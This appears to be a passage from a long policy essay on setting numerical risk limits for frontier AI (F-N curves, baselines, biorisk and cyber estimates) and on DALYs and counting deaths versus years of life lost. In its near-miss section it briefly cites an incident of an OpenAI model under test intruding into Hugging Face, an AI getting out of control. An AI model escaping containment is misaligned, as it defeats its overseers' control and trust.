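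### Proposals with the numbers left blank

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for such a limit. It suggests a limit under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but it gives no values for X and Y. It shows an F-N diagram and a risk matrix as two ways to draw this kind of limit.

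The EU's Code of Practice also sets no numerical limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the Code accepts an estimate such as "X-Y%" paired with "X-Y EUR damage", but also a single word such as "moderate". It requires a safety margin that should allow for testing errors and for capability gains after testing.

Ziosi and colleagues list unsolved problems and deliberately propose no solutions, but they describe work on methods. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted techniques from aerospace and nuclear safety to trace paths forward from a model's capabilities and backward from the harm, much as event trees and fault trees do. Raman and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) proposed thresholds for harms that an F-N curve cannot show, such as toxicity, deception and discrimination.

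Limits from other industries give little guidance for AI because they vary so widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The method that Spouge and Skjong used for ships gives a far looser limit. If developers were held to the airlines' rate of 0.73 deaths per billion dollars of revenue, one that earns $10 billion a year would be allowed 7.3 expected deaths a year. If its worst accident would kill 1,000 people, C is about 1, a hundred times the British value. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue misses many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances. The airline comparison is also imperfect because most people killed in airline accidents are passengers, who chose to fly, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the product.

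### A model, a developer or the industry

The British limit generally covers one company's operations at one site. AI has three candidates for the equivalent.

If the limit applies to each model separately, a developer with ten models gets ten allowances and can get more by releasing more versions. It is also unclear where a model begins and ends, because customers retrain models and build them into other products. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to list what such a product depends on.

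A limit for each developer is closer to the British definition and harder to evade. But ten developers would still have ten allowances, and they all endanger the same people, as two chemical companies on neighbouring plots do. It is also harder to attribute harm to an AI developer than to trace a gas cloud to a chemical plant. Koessler and colleagues suggest the legal "but-for" test as a minimum, under which a harm counts only if it would not have happened without the model. But if an attacker uses one company's model when another's would have served equally well, removing either model alone would not have prevented the harm, so it would count against neither company.

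A limit for the whole industry would cover the total risk, but nobody could be punished for exceeding it. To enforce it, a regulator would have to divide it among developers, as the Dutch committee's formula divides a national limit among plants, and each new company would reduce the others' shares. The most workable arrangement is probably for a public body to derive each developer's limit from an industry total. Aviation provides a precedent for having a public body set limits, since the American regulator, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures.

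The limit must also specify which routes to disaster it covers. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A developer's limit could cover biological and cyber attacks together or separately, and each separate limit should be stricter than a combined one.

### What "per year" means for a short-lived model

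A yearly frequency can apply to a system that is in service for less than a year, just as a speed in kilometres per hour can apply to a drive of ten minutes. A model in service for four months at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year has about a 1-in-300,000 chance of causing the accident. If each model instead got a fixed allowance for its lifetime, a developer that replaced its model every four months would use three allowances a year. The limit should therefore apply to everything the developer has in service at the time.

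Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period may suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle. They note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the harm would fall outside the period. A regulator could fix this by assigning deaths to the year when the model helped develop the weapon. But if a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot end the exposure by withdrawing the model.

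### Attackers and missing records

Engineers can measure how often a type of valve fails because thousands of valves are in use. The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate because attackers respond to what they see. If a model makes an attack more likely to succeed, more people may try it. If safeguards block one route, attackers may switch to another. A decade without an attack may mean that attacks are difficult or that nobody capable has yet tried.

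The frequency on an AI developer's F-N curve is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how probable an informed person thinks the event is. The far right of a chemical plant's curve also rests on degrees of belief, but analysts can check their estimates against the plant's small accidents. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions with similar models. For terrorism, many specialists prefer "semi-quantitative" estimates, which combine numbers with a discussion of the threat.

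Cyberattacks are much more common than terrorist epidemics, yet the data are still poor. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Estimating the chance of success requires counting both successes and failures, but attackers reveal little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. Even with better data, the results could not go on an F-N graph because they are in expected dollars a year.

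### Total risk or added risk

The British limit covers a plant's entire risk, because without the plant there would be no accident. Hackers and pathogens exist without AI, so Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in risk that the AI causes. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. On an F-N graph, the increase at each death toll is the gap between the curve with the AI and the curve without it.

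Developers use different baselines for the F-N curve without the model, and some use their own previous model. Suppose a regulator lets each release add 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk of a given disaster compared with its predecessor. After 20 releases, the added risk would be 1 in 5,000 a year, even though every release complied. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem.

Other developers compare their model with what competitors already offer. By that measure, a tenth similar model adds almost no risk, even if the ten together add a great deal. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. A fixed baseline, such as the world before any of these models, avoids both problems, but each year it becomes harder to estimate what that world would have looked like.

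Small increases in risk are also hard to measure. In two of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, 2025-level AI appeared to lower the risk. They attribute this partly to the AI model they used to simulate experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder these attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline data.

### Published estimates of mass harm

Righetti estimated the risk that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model has six parameters:

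- the number of people with relevant training
- the share of them who could make a virus
- the share whom the authorities would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He put the yearly probability at 0.15% without new AI capabilities, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. He then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and helped them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the probability rose to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

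The 14,000 figure is the median of Righetti's simulated results. Because those results are so skewed, their mean, which a single F-N curve would use, is higher.

Righetti concludes that this increase, valued at about $100 billion a year, would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. But OpenAI's definition describes the size of an outcome, while his figure is an average over years with and without an epidemic. The typical epidemic in his estimate kills 2.5 million people, which would meet the definition however unlikely it was.

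A second estimate already has the form of a point on an F-N curve. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Because Righetti co-wrote this study too, its rough agreement with his own model is weaker support than agreement from an independent study would be.

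The British line allows 100,000 deaths only once in 10 million years. The experts' increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120,000 times that frequency. If twenty developers shared it equally, each would exceed the limit 6,000 times over, and would still exceed it if the estimate were a thousand times too high. A regulator who applied the line at this death toll would have to forbid the capability or drop the line, which was already doubtful at such scales.

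The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the increase. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points is still 10,000 times the British limit, although a difference that small between two medians may be noise.

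*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published figures. It was a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts gave estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and revised. The experts who rated "weapons and cyberattacks" gave an average probability of 21% that AI would cause catastrophic harm of this kind between 2025 and 2030 if current practices continued. The 95% confidence interval, 15.1% to 27.5%, describes the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual views. With pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations, the average was 12%.

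These percentages can't be plotted on an F-N graph, because "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify. If the two thresholds mark equally bad events, a death is worth $100,000, compared with about $20 million per casualty in California's law. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent, and say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

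### An invented developer on the graph

The size of the uncertainty matters much more near the line. Suppose a hypothetical developer's models lead to one serious attempt at a mass-casualty attack every 20 years (0.05 a year). Safeguards and police stop all but 1 in 10,000 attempts, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people.

The frequency of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 a year, and the expected number of deaths is 0.005 a year. The British limit at 1,000 deaths is 0.00001 a year, so the developer is at half the limit and passes. The table shows how the result changes if each of the three estimates could be ten times too low or ten times too high.

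| Case | Frequency per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Compared with the British limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 0.000005 | 1,000 | 0.005 | Half the limit |
| Attempts ten times as frequent | 0.00005 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 times over |
| Success also ten times as likely | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 50 times over |
| Death toll also ten times as high | 0.0005 | 10,000 | 5 | 500 times over |
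| All three ten times lower | 0.00000005 | 100 | 0.000005 | 2,000 times under |

On the graph, the single curve becomes a band. Its lower edge is flat at 0.00000005 and ends at 100 deaths. Its upper edge is flat at 0.0005, ten thousand times higher, and ends at 10,000 deaths. Part of the band is above the limit and part is below it, and expected deaths are a million times higher at the upper extreme than at the lower.

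The three errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If they are independent, and each estimate is log-normally distributed with a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten, then the expected deaths have a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 54 of the central figure. The developer still has about a 39% chance of being over the limit. Averaging over the uncertainty gives 0.09 expected deaths a year, nine times what a single-accident hazard on the line would cause. The developer therefore meets the limit if judged by the central estimate but exceeds it if judged by the average.

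The errors may not be independent either, since an expert who underestimates how many attackers there are may also underestimate their skill. Murray and colleagues allow for this by drawing all the estimates in a given simulation run from the same expert.

### Elicitation, near misses and indirect use

The usual reply to the lack of data is that other industries also ask experts for estimates. Elicitation at least makes people state which step they disagree about, but it is slow. One of Murray and colleagues' models required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. They approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. For one ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

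Experts can also be wrong about things that can be checked. Most participants in Williams and colleagues' study thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025.

A laboratory trial in mid-2025 tested how much access to language models improved people's practical skills in biology. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the result better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After participants saw the result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved much closer together, and most fell slightly. This agreement is useful, but nobody can yet check whether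 the estimates are right.

Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. The intrusion into Hugging Face by an OpenAI model killed nobody, but it is evidence about how often a model under test gets out. Near misses can't confirm a very small probability, however. If every recorded attempt has failed, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below about three divided by the number of attempts. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the invented developer would need records of 30,000 failed attempts. At one attempt every 20 years, collecting them would take 600,000 years. Near-miss data are more useful for the steps that happen often, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

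Koessler and colleagues' main recommendation is to use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. For the invented developer, the limit of 0.00001 a year and the attempt rate of 0.05 imply that an attempt's chance of success must stay below 1 in 5,000. Its staff would then ask what capabilities would raise the chance that far, and set the threshold below that level. If the same limit governed biology and cybersecurity, outsiders could at least ask whether the two thresholds were equally strict.

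The uncertainty remains. If attempts are ten times as frequent as assumed, the chance of success must stay below 1 in 50,000, and the threshold is in the wrong place. But the company makes that judgement in advance, when it has less to gain from a convenient answer than it would just before a release. Companies still have an incentive to produce low estimates, so Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor judge each step, which makes it harder to manipulate the overall estimate.

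They also argue that, for now, a risk limit should inform decisions rather than determine them. Crossing it might oblige the developer to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests with outside evaluators. Notifying a regulator would also involve governments, which have some of the information missing from the calculation. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, but intelligence agencies know more about how many people might attempt an attack.

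## What does a disability-adjusted life year count?

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one lost year of full health. Health economists use it to measure injury and illness as well as death, whereas an F-N curve covers only death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two.

The DALY comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which the World Bank commissioned to compare the damage that different diseases do. The work began in 1991 (Bhutta 2025, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*), and the first results, published in 1993, covered 106 conditions in eight world regions. The Bank built its 1993 World Development Report, *Investing in Health*, around the DALY and compared health programmes by their cost per DALY prevented. Ranking diseases by deaths would have understated the damage from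 depression, back pain and blindness, which cause much ill health but seldom kill.

*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), published in October, gives the study's latest results. It estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, or about four months of healthy life for every person alive. In 1990, when the population was about a third smaller, the total was 2.74 billion. Researchers were still using this release in May 2026, for *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026).

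### The formulas and an example

A DALY total has two parts. Years of life lost (YLL) cover deaths, and years lived with disability (YLD) cover ill health among people who are still alive:

YLL = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

YLD = cases × disability weight × duration in years

DALYs = YLL + YLD

"Disability" here means any loss of health, however short, so a broken wrist counts. The disability weight is a number from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Remaining life expectancy comes from the same standard table for every country. If researchers used each country's own figures, the death of a 30-year-old would count for less in a poor country than in a rich one. The first editions set life expectancy at birth at 80 years for men and 82.5 for women, but a single table now covers both sexes.

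Suppose the pipeline explosion at the invented chemical plant kills ten people who each had 40 years left to live. Another five people live with spinal cord injuries for 40 years, and 20 have serious burns that heal in three months. The disability weights below are real, and the other numbers are invented.

| Outcome | People | Years each | Weight | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 | 40 | 1 | 400 |
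| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 5 | 40 | 0.296 | 59.2 |
| Burns over a fifth or more of the body | 20 | 0.25 | 0.314 | 1.6 |
| Total | 35 | | | 460.8 |

The injured account for 13% of the DALYs, but they would be 25 of the 35 people in California's count of deaths and serious injuries. In DALYs, each spinal injury here equals about three-tenths of a death and each burn about one five-hundredth, whereas European railways count every serious injury as one-tenth of a death.

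DALYs are summed across people, so a thousand accidents that each kill one person score the same as one accident that kills a thousand people of the same ages. An analyst who wants to count the large accident as worse has to add a separate weight. The victims' ages affect the score, though whether they should is disputed. Harms outside health, such as stolen savings, are not counted.

Since its 2010 edition, the study has calculated YLD by multiplying the number of people who have a condition by its weight, and no longer by its duration. The five people with spinal injuries would then add about 1.5 DALYs in each of the next 40 years, instead of 59 at once. This suits yearly measurement of a population's health, but it makes the injuries from a single disaster look small in the year it happens. The older formula is better for measuring a disaster's whole toll.

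Adding the weights of a person's several conditions could give a loss greater than death, so GBD 2023 multiplies the shares of full health that each condition leaves. Blindness has a weight of 0.187 and complete hearing loss 0.215, so a person with both keeps 0.813 × 0.785 = 0.638 of full health. The combined weight is 0.362, compared with 0.402 by addition.

### How researchers obtain the weights

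Every comparison between an illness and a death depends on the disability weights, which somebody has to choose. For the 1996 edition, ten health experts rated 483 conditions, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. In a "person trade-off", which was part of the exercise, they considered, for example, how many blind people would have to gain a year of life to match the value of an extra year for 1,000 healthy people. An answer of 2,000 implied that a year of life with blindness was worth half a healthy year, which gave blindness a weight of 0.5.

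The organisers chose professionals because they know many conditions and can compare them. People who have a condition know it best but may know little about the others, and those who have adapted to it may understate the health they have lost. The argument for asking the public is democratic, since the weights inform public policy.

For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) surveyed 13,902 members of the public in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 through an open website. For each question, respondents read plain descriptions of two imaginary people and said which one was healthier.

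The researchers inferred the distances between conditions from how often people disagreed. If respondents split almost evenly over which of two conditions is worse, the two are probably about equally severe, and if nearly everyone agrees, they are far apart. This puts all the conditions on one scale, but it does not show where death belongs on it.

To fix that point, some web respondents compared health programmes. Someone who thinks that preventing 1,000 deaths does as much good as preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong illness implicitly gives the illness a weight of 0.2. The researchers used answers about 30 conditions to convert the scale for all 220.

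Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. They published weights for 235 conditions, of which these are six:

| Condition | Weight | Years with the condition equal to one year lost to death |
|---|---|---|
| Mild impairment of distance vision | 0.003 | 333 |
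| Concussion | 0.110 | 9 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 5 |
| Moderate episode of major depression | 0.396 | 2.5 |
| Untreated spinal cord injury at the neck | 0.732 | 1.4 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 1.3 |

The uncertainty is considerable. The 95% interval for moderate depression runs from 0.267 to 0.531.

### How far to trust the numbers

The exchange rate between illness and death has the weakest evidence. The household surveys left out the programme questions, so Salomon and colleagues could not say whether people in different countries trade illness against death in the same way. Web respondents answered these questions, but 93% of them had higher education and 44% lived in the United States. The European respondents of 2013 answered them too, but the researchers judged the answers invalid and reused the earlier ones. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* also borrowed the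 global scale, partly because web surveys of the public had produced poor answers to such questions.

The order of the conditions is better supported. In the 2012 study, each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. But individual weights can still differ widely when the correlation is high. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a survey of 37,318 people, 55 of 226 weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two.

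The wording of a description can affect a weight even more than nationality does. In 2012, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033, about the same as mild anxiety. The researchers then rewrote the description to mention difficulty in communicating and relating to other people, and the weight rose to 0.215. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after they added incontinence to its description. With the earlier weight, the five spinal injuries in the explosion would count for 9.4 DALYs instead of 59.2.

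The wording of a description can also bring in judgements unrelated to health. Salomon and colleagues suspected that their weights for drug dependence were too high because the descriptions mentioned drug use, and some respondents may have rated the person as less healthy out of moral disapproval.

### Age-weighting and discounting

The DALY of the 1990s contained two further value judgements. The first was age-weighting, which multiplied each year of life by a factor that depended on the person's age x:

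W(x) = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

The age-weighting factor is zero at birth, peaks at about 1.5 at age 25, and falls to 0.7 by 70. Its defenders pointed out that young and middle-aged adults support children and the elderly, so their illnesses harm other people more. Critics objected that it ranked people by their usefulness. Applied consistently, the defenders' argument would also give extra weight to parents, nurses and high earners, which the study's designers did not want.

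The second judgement was discounting, which reduced the value of future years by 3% a year. A year of life 23 years ahead counted half as much as the present one, and the ten deaths in the explosion would have counted for 233 years instead of 400. At this rate, one death today would outweigh 20 similar deaths a century from now.

Economists discounted future health because they also discount future costs, since money invested today buys more later. If they discounted only costs, a programme would always look like better value if it started a year later, and by the same reasoning it would never start. This is a serious argument about when to spend a budget, but it does not show that a person who loses a year of health in 2050 loses less health than one who loses a year now.

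The study dropped both adjustments in its 2010 edition, after years of criticism, because its designers had decided that the DALY should measure lost health without building in social priorities. Analysts who compare the costs of treatments can still apply discounting themselves. DALY totals from before and after the change are not comparable, which is one reason the researchers recalculate the totals for every year back to 1990 in each new edition.

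### DALYs and QALYs

Health services that decide which treatments to pay for, such as Britain's, more often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A QALY is a year of full health gained, so treatments should produce QALYs and prevent DALYs. The QALY scale assigns 1 to full health and 0 to death, the reverse of the DALY scale. A drug that gives a patient ten more years at a quality of 0.7 produces seven QALYs.

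QALYs need no standard lifespan, because the analyst compares outcomes for the same patient with and without a drug. Quality scores usually come from what people would give up to avoid a condition, whereas the newer disability weights come from judgements about who is healthier. A quality score of 0.7 therefore does not always correspond to a disability weight of 0.3. Some QALY scales also allow negative scores for conditions that people consider worse than death, while a disability weight cannot exceed 1. The DALY fits disasters better because it measures the healthy life lost in an event.

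### Do the weights devalue disabled people?

The most serious criticism of the DALY is that it counts a year of a disabled person's life as worth less than a year of anyone else's. Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord criticized the 1996 person trade-off for this in *The value of DALY life* (1999). The criticism is hard to deny, because the experts in that trade-off explicitly weighed years of life for disabled people against years for healthy people.

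In *Disability-adjusted life years: a critical review* (1997), the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson distinguished between using the unit to measure the amount of ill health and using it to decide who gets treatment. Suppose a hospital can save only one of two patients, each of whom would live another 40 years if saved. One has a treated spinal cord injury. Saving the patient without the injury prevents 40 DALYs. Saving the patient with the injury prevents 40 lost years but adds 40 × 0.296 = 11.8 years lived with disability, a net gain of 28.2. A hospital that prevents as many DALYs as it can will therefore save the patient without the injury.

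The discrimination comes from subtracting the years the survivor lives with the injury. When researchers count years lost to death, they use the standard life expectancy whether or not the victim was disabled, so the two patients' deaths would each add 40 years to a disaster's toll.

Disability scholars add that much of the difficulty of living with an impairment comes from a lack of ramps, interpreters or willing employers, and that people without disabilities misjudge what life with a disability is like. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox* (1999), and more than half described their quality of life as good or excellent.

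The study's researchers reply that the weights measure health, not a person's worth or quality of life. Salomon and colleagues concede that the first edition did not clearly separate health from wellbeing, and present the new survey question as the remedy. In their sense of health, a deaf person can be less healthy than a hearing person and just as happy. They suggest that the weight for blindness may have fallen from 0.60 to about 0.20 partly because of the new question.

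The reply works for the question about which person is healthier. It is less convincing for the questions that set the scale, because respondents who weigh preventable deaths against preventable illness are close to setting priorities. The reply also does not help the patient in the hospital, whose chances depend on how the hospital uses the number.

Changing the weights cannot solve the hospital's problem either. When the weight for the spinal injury rose from 0.047 to 0.296, preventing or curing the injury became six times as valuable, but the value of saving the life of someone who has it fell from 38.1 DALYs to 28.2. A hospital can avoid this trade-off by counting every life it saves at the full standard life expectancy and using the weights only to compare treatments that improve health.

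## Should a catastrophe be counted in deaths or in years of life lost?

Suppose one disaster kills 10,000 people who had 12 years left to live on average, and another kills 5,000 people who had 45. The first is twice as bad if we count deaths. If we count years of life lost, the part of a DALY total that covers death, the second is nearly twice as bad, at 225,000 years to the first's 120,000.

The ranking reverses because each victim of the second disaster lost 3.75 times as many years of life, while the first disaster killed only twice as many people. If the first had killed 20,000, it would be worse in both deaths and years of life lost.

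### How old the victims of real pandemics were

COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza differed in much the same way. Goldstein and Lee (2020), in *Demographic perspectives on the mortality of COVID-19 and other epidemics*, estimated that the average American who died of COVID-19 had 11.7 years left to live, compared with 38.8 years for victims of the 1918 influenza, who were about 30 on average. They compared a hypothetical million American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 with the 675,000 American influenza deaths in 1918. COVID-19 has the higher death toll, but the influenza deaths amount to about 26 million lost years of life, compared with about 12 million for COVID-19.

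Goldstein and Lee got 11.7 years for COVID-19 by averaging the remaining years of victims of every age, and 38.8 years for the 1918 influenza by taking the life expectancy of a person of the average victim's age. The second method gives 9.6 years for COVID-19, so the average death in 1918 took away three to four times as many years, whichever COVID-19 figure is used. The population had also tripled by 2020. Relative to population, the influenza killed more people too, 6.4 per 1,000 against 3 for COVID-19.

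The official American estimate for the 2009 influenza pandemic was 12,000 deaths, a third of the usual figure for a winter of seasonal flu, and critics had called the pandemic mild. But the average age of people with confirmed fatal infections in 2009 was 37, compared with about 76 for people who die of seasonal flu. Viboud, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost*, therefore recalculated the toll in years of life lost and compared it with the tolls of earlier pandemics, adjusted to the American population of 2000.

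CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Study: In life-years lost, H1N1 pandemic had sizable impact* (2010) that the highest estimate for the 2009 H1N1 pandemic was 44,100 deaths and 1.97 million years of life lost. The 1968 pandemic killed nearly twice as many people (86,000) but took fewer years of life (1.69 million).

This reversal depends on which estimate for 2009 is used and on how old the victims are assumed to have been. At the lowest estimate, 7,500 deaths and 334,000 years of life lost, 1968 was far worse in both units. The highest estimate also includes people who died of heart or lung disease that the flu had aggravated. Viboud and colleagues assigned these people, who were probably older, the same ages as 468 people with confirmed infections. If the victims in the highest estimate lost 38 years each on average, instead of the assumed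 45, the two pandemics would be about level.

According to *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality*, the 2009 pandemic caused 612 deaths in the Netherlands, compared with 1,956 in an average flu season. The pandemic also caused fewer years of life lost, but the gap was smaller, at 15,845 compared with 17,908.

A third measure, the drop in life expectancy, makes the difference between young and old victims look larger still. *Mortality in Switzerland in 2021* describes estimates that 1918 was about three times as bad as 2020 by excess deaths and about ten times as bad by lost life expectancy. Goldstein and Lee think life expectancy at birth is misleading for epidemics, because it assumes that people live through the same epidemic every year of their lives. A million COVID-19 deaths would cut American life expectancy for 2020 by 2.94 years, but the population would lose less than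 a thousandth of its remaining years of life.

### A longer loss and a fair innings

The main argument for counting years is that losing more years of life is a greater loss. Safety measures can only postpone death, so it matters by how long. A heatwave that kills 100 patients a week before they would have died of their illnesses has the same death toll as a fire that kills 100 schoolchildren, but the heatwave takes about two years of life in total and the fire several thousand.

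The "fair innings" argument, which the health economist Alan Williams defended in 1997, also favours the young, but on the basis of how long people have already lived. It holds that everyone has a claim to a normal span of perhaps 70 years, and that someone who dies earlier has missed part of it.

The two arguments can lead to different choices. Suppose a rescuer can save either a terminally ill 30-year-old with three years to live or a healthy 75-year-old with 12 years left. Counting years favours saving the 75-year-old, while the fair-innings argument favours saving the 30-year-old.

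Some epidemiologists use a unit closer to the fair innings, in which years after a fixed age are not counted. *Premature mortality attributable to COVID-19* counts years lost only up to age 80 and reports an average of 8.7 per death in 17 countries up to August 2020. The national averages ran from 2.7 years in Australia to 19.3 in Ukraine. Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and colleagues (2021), in *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries*, used no such cut-off and found an average of 16 years, although the average victim was 72.9 years old. The gap comes partly from the choice of countries and partly from the cut-off, since the first paper counts no lost years for a victim aged 85.

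### One life each

The argument for counting deaths is that death is a total loss for the person who dies, whatever their age. This argument is most persuasive when somebody else imposes the danger on the victims. A hospital allocating scarce treatment may reasonably consider which patient would gain more years, but murder is the same crime whether the victim is 20 or 80. Most of the AI disasters that the current rules describe, such as attacks and failures of control, are harms that some people would impose on others.

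Two economists, Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten, argued in 2003 for counting years of life, using an example described in the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003). A nursing home and a nursery are on fire, and the fire chief's only pump can save either 11 old people or 10 toddlers. Hahn and Wallsten thought he should obviously save the toddlers. The advocacy group replied that a real town would have enough pumps, but this avoids the question, because safety budgets are limited.

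A better reply is that the example does not justify counting years. If each toddler has 75 years left and each nursing-home resident has eight, 10 toddlers would lose 750 years and 93 residents would lose 744, so a chief who counts years must save the toddlers even if 93 residents will die. Many people who would save 10 toddlers over 11 residents would hesitate to save them over 93. They give age some weight, but much less than counting years does.

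Deaths are also easier to count than years of life lost, which require every victim's age and an estimate of how long each would otherwise have lived. People who die in an epidemic were often ill already, so a life table (the average remaining years of life at each age) overstates the years they lost. Goldstein and Lee cite an estimate that the overstatement is only about a year per COVID-19 death, or around 8%.

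Death tolls also have large errors. Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues compared recorded COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths in 19 countries and found that the recorded deaths understated years of life lost by a factor of three on average. Errors in the death toll carry over into the years lost, so counting years adds new sources of error without removing any.

### The "senior discount" of 2003

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed Clear Skies, a proposal to reduce pollution from power plants, American regulators argued publicly about whether the value of preventing a death should depend on age. The EPA's main analysis valued every death prevented at $6.1 million. According to a Federalist Society newsletter, a second analysis used $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for those over 70. Opponents called the difference the "senior discount", or the "senior death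 discount".

The plan's benefits were $93 billion in the first analysis and $11 billion in the second. The lower value for older people can explain only part of that fall. Even if everyone the plan saved had been over 70, valuing each life at $2.3 million instead of $6.1 million would have reduced the benefits only to about $35 billion.

The discount came from a 1982 British survey by Michael Jones-Lee, which suggested that older people would pay less to reduce their risk of death. Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington, repeated the question in the United States and found no meaningful difference by age. Jones-Lee told the *Miami Herald* that he "certainly wouldn't argue for my 1982 figure".

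The method drew strong protests. Senator Joseph Lieberman called it a "cynical tool" in a letter that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published as *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*. On 7 May 2003, EPA administrator Christine Todd Whitman announced that the agency would stop using the method. On 30 May, John Graham, who oversaw regulation at the White House budget office, advised other agencies not to use it either.

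The Federalist Society's newsletter complained that non-economists had confused economic value with moral value. The complaint has merit, since the figures were meant to reflect what people pay for small reductions in their own risk, not to rank people by worth. But the discount failed by that standard, because the newer evidence showed that older Americans would pay about as much as younger ones. The episode therefore settles little about whether age should matter in principle, but it does show how voters may react to a discount of only 37%. Counting years at a constant value would discount the victims in the first invented disaster by 73% relative to those in the second.

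### How governments value lives and years

Graham still supported counting years, but he recommended that agencies present their results in both lives and years of life and use a higher value per year for older people. The Center for Effective Government answered that older people would still count for less in total, and that raising the value per year until age made no difference would make counting years pointless.

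The budget office adopted his compromise in September 2003 in Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the circular says that the value of a life should not vary with age, but suggests that agencies also consider values per year of life, which should be larger for "senior citizens". It doesn't say how much larger, or what age group it means. An executive order of January 2025 told the office to reinstate this text in place of a 2023 revision.

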